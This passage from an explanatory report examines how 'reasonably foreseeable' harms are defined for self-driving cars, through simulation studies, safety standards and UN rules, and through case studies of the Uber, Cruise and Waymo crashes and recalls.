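| Lidar system, same course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

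A developer who relied on the full simulation would have rejected the camera network for the course it could drive and approved it for the room where it failed every time. To find out why the lidar system did worse in reality, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. It then completed all eight real runs, so the problem was detecting the obstacles, which the simulation had not revealed because its sensor data was too clean.

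Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every row, but it needs a physical car and a track, so a developer can't run it millions of times overnight. The experiment also had few runs, and a toy car in a laboratory differs greatly from a robotaxi in traffic. Commercial simulators may well be more accurate. Still, the experiment shows that passing a simulated test can be very weak evidence of safety unless somebody has checked that simulator against reality for that kind of failure.

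Researchers seldom check whether crashes in simulation match crashes on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving. Of these, 107 measured sensor data or perception, for example by comparing how well software detected objects in real and simulated images. Only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions or near misses. More realistic simulated images may help, but they don't establish that the car will crash in the same places.

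Developers still need to test on real roads. Betschinske and Schrimpf (2025) reviewed ways to reduce road testing and found none that could fully replace it. Road testing exposes other people to the failures the developer is trying to find, so the size of the first release matters. With a few cars, safety drivers and a narrow operational design domain, a new type of failure is likely to appear first in one supervised car. If the developer instead puts the same policy into thousands of cars overnight, the failure may appear in many of them at once.

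## How do safety standards and vehicle rules define "reasonably foreseeable"?

A developer cannot test for every failure, so engineering standards and vehicle regulations help decide when it may stop looking and release the car. Several of them make the developer responsible for whatever is "reasonably foreseeable", but they usually don't define how rare or strange an event must be to fall outside the phrase. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that engineers, regulators, lawyers and the public need a common understanding of words such as "safety" and "risk". The same is true of "foreseeable", which an engineer may take to mean common enough to appear in the data, while a lawyer may take it to mean something a careful person would have thought of.

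### Known and unknown hazards

Car safety engineering traditionally dealt with broken parts, such as a short circuit in a brake controller. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers these faults. But a self-driving car can hit someone even when every part works as built, for example because its software fails to recognise a person carrying a mattress. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the engineering discipline for these hazards, and its main standard is ISO 21448, from the International Organization for Standardization. ISO (2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or inadequate system performance.

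ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four groups, shown here with invented examples.

| | The car behaves hazardously | The car copes |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows the scenario | In tests, the car brakes late for people who step out from behind vans | A person crosses at a painted crosswalk in daylight |
| The developer does not know the scenario | The car brakes late for people on streets without crosswalk paint, which nobody has tested | A person crosses on stilts, and the car stops |

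Engineers try to shrink both hazardous groups. For a known hazard, they can change the system, restrict where it operates or have it hand control to a person. They have to discover an unknown hazard before they can fix it.

To find hazards, developers look for functional insufficiencies and for triggering conditions, the features of a scenario that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. If a network relies on crosswalk paint, that reliance is the insufficiency and a street without paint is the triggering condition. The two correspond roughly to the mechanism and the situation in the four levels of description. An engineer who knows a camera's weakness can work out that low sun will trigger it. But engineers can't read a learned policy's weaknesses from its parameters, so they have to begin the search with situations.

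ISO 21448 also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which results from predictable human behaviour. A driver who switches on a motorway system in a city misuses it directly, and city conditions may trigger a failure. A driver who stops watching the road misuses the system indirectly, leaving nobody ready to correct its mistakes. The standard excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which it calls "feature abuse". Hanging a weight on the steering wheel to fool a sensor would probably count as feature abuse. But if thousands of owners buy such weights, the practice is easy to foresee, so the exclusion depends on whether the driver is to blame as well as on whether the action is foreseeable.

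ISO 21448 has other exclusions that are relevant to Calo's hybrid, the car that poisoned a family by running its engine in the garage. The standard excludes toxicity, heat and similar hazards unless the intended function of the electronics directly causes them. It also covers only functions that need awareness of the car's surroundings to be safe. A program that saves fuel in a parked car may not qualify, so a team that relied on this standard alone might never have considered the risk of exhaust in a garage. The standard also excludes eye damage from lidar beams. These hazards are still foreseeable, but developers need other standards to address them.

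Nobody can list the unknown scenarios, so developers judge their combined risk. Before the final tests, the developer sets an acceptance criterion, such as causing no more injuries than human drivers do, and converts it into a target for testing. If the developer accepts one dangerous manoeuvre per million hours, about 3 million hours without one would support that figure with 95 per cent confidence, by the rule of three. The driving has to resemble ordinary use, because scenarios written by engineers would mostly test hazards they already knew about.

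ISO 21448 does not set the acceptable rate, so the developer has to choose and defend one. A developer that followed the standard will therefore have estimated the remaining risk from scenarios it hadn't thought of. After a crash, it can argue that it didn't know about the particular scenario, but not that it had no reason to expect unknown scenarios.

### Training data, checklists and other drivers

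ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this kind of analysis to AI components. Under it, developers write safety requirements for the training data, look for gaps, and revise the data when evidence from the road shows that they missed something. For a policy that will drive in cities, one requirement might be a minimum number of clips in which people cross away from crosswalks, though such requirements help only with gaps that somebody has thought of.

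UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped to write, applies to the whole autonomous product. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists safety cases, behavioural transparency and system-level assurance among its subjects. UL 4600 contains long checklists of hazards and common engineering mistakes, including flaws in training data and poor performance on rare inputs. The developer has to address each required item or explain why it does not apply. A developer would struggle to call a harm unforeseeable if the hazard was on a published checklist for its industry.

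UL 4600 also uses safety performance indicators, measurements that can show part of a safety case is wrong. If a developer claims that its car detects pedestrians at 60 metres in rain, the indicator could be the share of pedestrians the car first detects at a shorter distance. By tracking that share, the developer could spot a problem before anyone is hurt.

IEEE 2846, a standard from a professional body for engineers, lists the assumptions about other road users that a developer must consider, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, how fast a neighbouring car might move sideways and how long another driver might take to react. It leaves the numerical values to developers and regulators.

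Those values affect how the car drives. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed v when the one in front brakes as hard as the developer has assumed it can, at a. The self-driving car reacts after t seconds and brakes at b. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of:

vt + v²/2b − v²/2a

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second and b = 6 m/s², the gap is 15 metres if the car in front can also brake at 6 m/s². If it can brake at 8 m/s², the gap is 34 metres. A developer that prepares for the harder braking will leave room for other drivers to cut in, which is another hazard. Deciding what is reasonable to expect of other drivers therefore means weighing one risk against another as well as predicting what drivers will do.

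### A ban on foreseeable and preventable collisions

UN Regulation 157 (2020) sets conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways while the person in the driver's seat looks away but stays available to take over. One condition is that the system, while switched on, "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2022) points out that the regulation puts no number on either term, so developers and approval authorities may disagree about what it bans.

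Both conditions have to hold. If a motorist swerves into the self-driving car from a few centimetres away, the collision may be foreseeable but impossible to prevent. To help authorities decide which collisions are preventable, an annex to the regulation describes two mathematical models of a "competent and careful" human driver. The models cover a car that cuts in, a car that leaves the lane and reveals a slower one, and a car ahead that brakes. If the model driver avoids a collision in simulation, the self-driving car should avoid it too.

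In the first model, the driver does not respond to a neighbouring car until it drifts more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its own lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The driver brakes only if the two cars would collide within 2 seconds at their current speeds, and brakes hard, at about 7.6 m/s². The regulation gives no source for these numbers, although Japan's carmakers' association has published some background.

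The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts both cars' paths and brakes in proportion to the danger. It starts braking gently, at no more than 4 m/s², when the other car's movement looks only slightly risky, and can brake at up to 6 m/s² when a collision appears imminent.

### Two model drivers in 38 near-crashes

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on real emergencies. They used data from SHRP2, an American study that recorded the driving of more than 3,000 volunteers for two years. From 685 recorded cut-ins, they and an earlier team selected 38 near-crashes in which an attentive driver had braked to avoid a car that moved into the lane. They left out cases with poor video or sharp curves. They also left out cases in which the driver steered away, since the models can only brake.

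The researchers rebuilt each event in a simulator, removed the human's braking and let each model drive instead. With no reaction, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

| | First model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Typical timing against the human driver | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

In all three crashes, the other car moved sideways quickly. The first model has a fixed delay of 1.15 seconds, regardless of urgency. In that time, a car drifting across at 0.5 metres per second moves about 0.6 metres, but one moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.7 metres, roughly half a lane.

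The Fuzzy Safety Model had the opposite fault. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the human did, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues argue that it reacts to small movements that even a careful person would ignore.

The human drivers have a perfect record partly because the researchers studied only near-crashes. But only 3 of the original 685 events were crashes, so leaving them out changed little. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and the researchers think the group was probably no safer than average. So the first model, which is supposed to represent good drivers, was worse than fairly ordinary drivers at avoiding these crashes.

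A self-driving car that did no better than the first model could pass while causing crashes that ordinary drivers avoid. If the Fuzzy Safety Model were the benchmark, an authority might classify a crash as preventable when no human driver could have prevented it. The test covered only 38 events, all of them cut-ins. Still, the two models' results differ enough that the choice between them can determine whether Regulation 157 prohibits a particular collision.

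### Turning "reasonably foreseeable" into a number

De Gelder and Op den Camp, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, proposed a way to calculate which scenarios are reasonably foreseeable. The developer lists the types of scenario in the car's operational design domain, such as cut-ins. From recorded driving, it counts how often each type occurs and measures details such as the speeds and the gap between the cars. Software places a small bump at each measured value and adds the bumps together to form a smooth curve. The developer chooses a probability and uses the curve to set limits, so that the chance of a car meeting a scenario outside them in an hour of driving is below that probability. Scenarios within the limits are reasonably foreseeable, and the car has to handle them.

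With 63 hours of recorded driving and a threshold of 1 per cent per hour, the researchers calculated limits for three types of scenario:

| Type of scenario | Outside the limits | Simulated driver's chance of a collision per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes | It starts above 50 m/s, slows by more than 35 m/s or brakes harder than 5.47 m/s² | About 1 in 4,100 |
| Another car cuts in | The gap is less than 0.81 metres | About 1 in 310 |
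| The car approaches a slower vehicle | It approaches a stationary vehicle at 38.6 m/s or more | About 1 in 21 million |

The last column gives their estimate of what is preventable. They simulated a driver with a realistic reaction time and limited braking in many versions of each scenario, using importance sampling. An authority could use the results as a benchmark for a self-driving car. The figures are probabilities per scenario, so calculating a crash rate requires multiplying them by how often each scenario occurs.

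The cut-in figure suggests the simulated driver is not very skilled. If a motorist meets one cut-in every ten hours, which is probably too few for a busy motorway, the simulated driver would crash in a cut-in about every 3,100 hours, or every 310,000 kilometres at 100 km/h. American drivers average 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash of any kind. Police reports miss minor bumps, which may explain part of the difference. De Gelder and Op den Camp chose a simple driver model to demonstrate the method, and they want more research on the model's realism before anyone relies on the results.

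The threshold matters even more. A chance of 1 per cent per hour means one scenario outside the limits in every 100 hours, on average. For a fleet:

100,000 hours × 0.01 per hour = 1,000 scenarios

That figure is for one type of scenario, so three types could produce about 3,000. Waymo's fleet drives 100,000 hours in less than a week, assuming its cars average 25 mph. Most of these scenarios would not end in a crash, but a developer that expects 1,000 of them in a week can't sensibly call them unforeseeable.

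De Gelder and Op den Camp recognise this and suggest a much lower threshold for large fleets. They used 1 per cent because they had only 63 hours of data. Even 1 per cent is low for so little data, which would contain an average of 0.63 scenarios beyond the limit. The limit therefore depends partly on the shape of the curve where there are few or no measurements. To allow only one scenario outside the limits per 100,000 hours, a developer would need a threshold of 0.001 per cent per hour and would have to record about a million hours to observe ten such scenarios.

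### When a harm falls outside the data

A critic could object that limits of this kind excuse a developer for a harm merely because nobody recorded or simulated it. For example, Regulation 157's first model driver, which the regulation treats as competent and careful, brakes at 7.6 m/s², so a car ahead driven the same way could exceed the braking limit of 5.47 m/s². With that limit in the earlier formula, a self-driving car at 108 km/h would need a gap of only 8 metres. At that distance, it would hit a car ahead that braked at 7.6 m/s². The developer could then point to the 63 hours of data and call the collision unforeseeable, even though every driver knows that the car in front may brake as hard as it can.

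De Gelder and Op den Camp warn that the data must also match the operational design domain. Recordings from dry motorways in daylight will produce limits that are too narrow for snow. A developer that collected too little data would get a less reliable limit, which might also be more convenient for it.

Numerical limits on how vehicles move don't cover failures that a learned policy can make because of how something looks. For example, a vehicle might cut in at a gap of 20 metres, which is well within the limits, but a camera network could still fail to recognise it because of an unusual advertisement on its side. Measurements of speed and distance would not show that this scenario is rare.

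The method still gives a developer a minimum set of scenarios to handle, and an authority can check the calculation. A developer whose car fails within the limits has clearly missed something foreseeable. But hazards outside the limits can also be foreseeable, since people can anticipate them from physics, common sense or somebody else's crash. The hourly threshold also doesn't account for how severe a harm is or how much it would cost the developer to prevent, both of which American courts may weigh.

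### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for systems that do all of the driving, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules cover everything from cars that sometimes need a driver to take over to fully driverless ones.

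The two have different legal effects. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but Regulation 185 has a longer timetable. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. That points to the end of January 2027, and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives January as the starting date.

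Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 treaty to which the United States is a party. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and must explain in writing if it decides it can't. The regulation therefore does not by itself bind American carmakers. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will accept comments until at least July 2027.

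Both sets of rules depend less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. Japan's representative told a UN meeting in March that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release than on pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". The manufacturer must show that it has identified the hazards, reduced them and tested the system enough for its intended use. Authorities can examine the evidence, including whether a simulator is accurate enough to trust, and can demand audits or more tests.

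The new rules require the system to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. Regulation 157 uses the same phrase, but the new rules give manufacturers more freedom to decide what it means. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to treat this driver as a general point of comparison. Manufacturers would explain how they make the comparison, using a model driver, a description of good behaviour or a mixture of methods, and authorities would not assume that any one approach is better.

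This freedom avoids writing a flawed driver model into law, an advantage given the results on the 38 near-crashes. But a manufacturer could also choose the comparison its car would pass most easily. Collision Repair Mag reported that Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that the comparison needs "clear, objective and measurable safety criteria". Without such criteria, two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree about whether a careful driver would have prevented a crash.

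### What monitoring adds

Monitoring after release partly answers the objection about missing data. Under the new rules, manufacturers must keep measuring how their cars perform on the road and report the results, and the cars must record data relevant to safety. A limit calculated from 63 hours would then be only a starting point. After 100,000 hours, the developer could have 1,000 recordings of scenarios that its original limits excluded, and would have trouble arguing that another such scenario was unforeseeable.

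Near misses can provide this information before anyone is hurt. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on warning signs in the SHRP2 data, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The researchers tested whether simple measures could distinguish 1,402 crashes from normal driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), which means that a random crash would rank as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. This shows that the measure can be used to recognise danger, but not how far ahead it can predict a crash.

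A harm can also become foreseeable to a company because of what another company's cars encounter. In September, the UN working party on automated vehicles set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios. If manufacturers share what they find, a situation that one developer didn't expect, such as dead traffic lights, could become a test scenario for all of them.

But monitoring can't protect the first person injured by an unknown hazard. Reports also have to lead to repairs, and experts disagree about when they should. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE, an engineering association, proposed guidance that would treat a problem found on the road as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity justify that conclusion. This would keep trivial faults from forcing a recall, but it could also let a developer leave a strange failure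 unfixed because it had happened only once. That is dangerous if rare hazards together make up much of the risk.

Software updates add a further complication because the monitoring data come from the old version. The Netherlands proposed in October that manufacturers run an "AI management system" covering data, model development and changes, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that one aim is to avoid having to approve updated models again. Developers could then fix a newly discovered hazard quickly, but authorities would have to trust the developer's own process to catch any hazard the fix introduced.

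End-to-end networks make it harder to learn from a report. In a paper for the same October round of meetings, Japan wrote that it is hard to see how such a network makes decisions, reproduce its behaviour and find the root cause of an accident. If engineers know that a car hit a cyclist but not why, they can't tell which other streets have the same hazard. Japan proposed that the UN group first identify such problems, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then change the rules.

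## What did developers know before real crashes and recalls?

Accident reports and recall filings give some idea of what particular developers anticipated, while standards and vehicle rules describe what developers should anticipate. For each failure, one can ask whether the developer knew that this kind of harm could occur, in what situation and by what mechanism, and whether it should have recognized the risk from earlier events. It also matters whether the fault lay in a learned part of the system, in a rule that engineers wrote or in how the company ran its operations, although companies often don't disclose this.

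### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, far from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The fullest account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the US agency that investigates transport accidents.)

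The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | The software's label for her | The path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
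| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the SUV |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the SUV's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the SUV's way |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It then assumed a standard goal for that type of object, which was normally to follow the lane for vehicles and bicycles and to stay still for unknown objects. Even the correct label might not have saved her, because the software assigned pedestrians a goal of crossing only near a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing elsewhere only from the pedestrian's measured movement while the label stayed the same.

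Uber had also limited the software's braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, the software did nothing for one second. Uber wanted to avoid violent braking for false alarms and expected the operator to step in, but the car didn't alert her when the second began. If braking within the limits still couldn't prevent the collision after that second, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

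By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 44.6 mph would need about 42 metres to stop while obeying both braking limits. The SUV was still nearly 50 metres away when the software first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, so a correct prediction at that moment would have left enough room to stop. The one-second pause began 1.2 seconds before the impact. Full braking at that point would have roughly halved the collision speed, even if the brakes took 0.3 seconds to respond.

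The NTSB did not identify which parts of the software Uber had trained. The unstable labels probably came from a learned classifier. But Uber designed the software to discard the record of the pedestrian's movement, to leave out pedestrians who cross mid-block and to pause before braking. It reversed all three decisions after the crash. When Uber simulated the same scene with software from September 2018, the car recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and stopped in time.

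Uber knew that pedestrians crossed roads mid-block. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for this. The central reservation had a brick path that looked like a place to cross, although signs prohibited crossing there. The NTSB concluded that people crossing mid-block "should be an anticipated safety risk" in a city.

The crash records contained no such warning, and the people who drove the cars knew more about this danger than the statistics could show. That stretch of road had no recorded pedestrian injuries in ten years, and none of the 37 earlier incidents in Uber's records involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times without hitting a pedestrian, which, by the rule of three, excludes only collision rates above about one in 17,000 trips.

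Uber's engineers must have known about the individual rules, since they designed them, but the NTSB report does not show that anyone foresaw how the rules would combine. Keeping a backup system did not require foreseeing this. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the Volvo's emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others. Uber and Volvo solved both technical problems after the crash.

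Uber had also removed the second operator from each car about five months earlier, which let it run more cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though supervisors rarely looked at the video from inside the cars. Psychologists had known for decades that people are bad at monitoring a machine that seldom fails. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as the reason for several contributing failures. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in damages suits.

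### A manoeuvre meant to make things safer

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Koopman analysed the crash in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), using a report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The car was pulling over to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which a car can wait safely after something goes wrong. A damaged car is less likely to cause another collision at the side of the road. But the software had not detected the woman under the car. According to the recall filing Cruise made the month after the crash, the software had also misclassified the collision as a side impact, and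 it responded to side impacts by pulling over.

This kind of harm was familiar, since drivers sometimes run over people whom another car has knocked down. The NTSB's report on Tempe, published four years earlier, also describes how the impact pushed Herzberg under the SUV, which carried her along the road. That happened during the original impact, whereas Cruise's car had stopped and its software then started it moving again. Still, a developer that read the report had reason to ask how its own car would detect a person underneath.

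Cruise's engineers had programmed the manoeuvre, but the company apparently didn't anticipate that it could cause harm in this way. Cruise released the technical analysis only in redacted form, so it is unclear whether the failure to detect the woman came from a learned network.

After the crash, Cruise told NHTSA that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A small fleet could drive for a long time without such a crash. At that rate, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did by June 2026, would have one every two and a half weeks to six months.

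Earlier warnings seem to have concerned other problems. California regulators told Cruise to halve its fleet after a crash in August 2023, according to press coverage cited in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024). That was a reason for general caution, but it gave no specific warning about people trapped under a car.

The aftermath also makes it harder to say what "Cruise knew". The contractors who provided remote assistance seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, while the company's crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. A warning can therefore exist somewhere in a company without reaching anyone who could act on it. Cruise then failed to volunteer the dragging to regulators, which Quinn Emanuel blamed on poor leadership and "an 'us versus them' mentality with regulators", among other things. Cruise later paid the woman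 more than $8 million.

### A towed truck, gates and chains

In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, with the pickup angled across two lanes. A Waymo car hit the pickup, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit it too. Waymo explained in its February 2024 recall filing that its software had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go because it kept pointing in a different direction from the tow truck.

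Waymo knew that cars can hit other vehicles and that trucks tow vehicles, but it apparently had not anticipated a pickup being towed at that angle. The filing attributes the error to motion prediction, which is largely learned in Waymo's system, but does not establish whether the fault was in a network, its data or the code around it. The only obvious warning was the first collision, which came minutes before the second. Both cars misjudged the unfamiliar pickup because they ran the same software.

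The recall over gates and chains followed a longer series of warnings, and it shows that a recall date is a poor guide to when a company first knew about a problem. Waymo knew of 16 collisions with such barriers between 2022 and 2024, none of which injured anyone, and NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo filed the recall on 12 May 2025. It covered 1,212 vehicles with software from before the 7 November 2024 release, so newer software had been available for six months when Waymo filed.

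After the first few collisions, Waymo knew that its cars could hit barriers such as chains and thin bars. These are hard for sensors to detect, which may explain the collisions, but public records don't show whether the cars failed to detect the barriers or detected them and planned badly.

### School buses, before and after a fix

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it while the signals were still on.

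Waymo described the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

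The old features had not caused this behaviour before the update, so it emerged from their combination with the update. Waymo did not identify in the filing which parts were learned, and it left the form's box for the cause empty. A developer could hardly have worked out this exact interaction from the network's parameters, but it could have found the behaviour by testing each release with a simulated school bus, since the situation is ordinary and the law about it is clear.

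Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first known incident, which took place on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such incidents found the cause. Waymo decided on 30 October to release a fix outside its normal schedule and had installed it on all affected cars by 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the problem and no collisions.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after an incident in Georgia. It reasoned that because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, similar incidents had probably happened already. A single incident is weak evidence of a rate, but when the situation is ordinary and the mileage very large, the first incident filmed is unlikely to be the first that occurred.

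The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 school bus incidents involving Waymo cars. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were being picked up and dropped off. In a 24 November email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA's Topka (2025) asked whether the company would do so. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

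NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another incident, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

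In that incident, a person's wrong answer caused the behaviour that the software fix was supposed to prevent. Waymo had understood one mechanism well enough to fix it, but another could lead to the same danger. A designer might have asked why a single answer should be enough to make a stopped car drive on.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That may mean later changes worked, though incidents can occur without citations. The causes of most of the later incidents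 remain undisclosed, but whatever they are, Waymo could not call the situation unforeseen after its own recall.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo had a similar experience with freeway construction zones in 2026. According to the company's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

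Waymo said that in the May incidents its software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. It restricted freeway driving again, updated the software so that cars would recognise construction zones better and slow down in them, and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June. All its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

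*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide, for the second time that year according to Fortune. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents.

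Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reported that Waymo filed two recalls within days of the ban. Each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. One was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had fixed before filing. The other involved closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November. It was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

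Anyone who drives on freeways knows about construction zones, and by October Waymo had its own recall involving them. Waymo also knew some of the mechanisms, but the causes of the autumn incidents are not public. The filing date and the fix don't show whether the priorities that failed in May were learned or written by hand. Removing freeways from the operational design domain was a blunt response, but it didn't require understanding the cause.

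In both the May incidents and the school bus cases, the software prioritized a sensible aim, such as keeping out of a bus's way or avoiding a hazard, over a more important one. A developer can look for such conflicts, even if it can't interpret the network, by listing the car's aims and, for each pair, building test scenes in which satisfying one would violate the other.

### When the traffic lights went out

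On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped in the street and at junctions, adding to the congestion, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo explained afterwards that its software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote workers, and with signals out across the city, so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late.

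A calculation with invented figures shows why. If 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, nobody waits long. At 50 a minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute, so after ten minutes 100 cars are waiting. A new request then takes two and a half minutes to reach a worker, and the car may be blocking a junction during that time.

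This failure came mostly from a confirmation procedure and the number of people available to carry it out. As far as Waymo has disclosed, no learned part malfunctioned. Power cuts are a familiar hazard in any city. In August 2023, several Cruise cars stopped together and blocked a San Francisco street, which Cruise blamed on an overloaded wireless network near a music festival. A different link failed in that case, but it had already shown that a group of robotaxis could lose timely remote help at the same time.

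### Sun glare in Arizona

In 2023, 71-year-old Johna Story got out of her car on an Arizona highway to direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in sun glare. A Tesla Model Y with Full Self-Driving switched on hit her at high speed and killed her. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes this as the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation.

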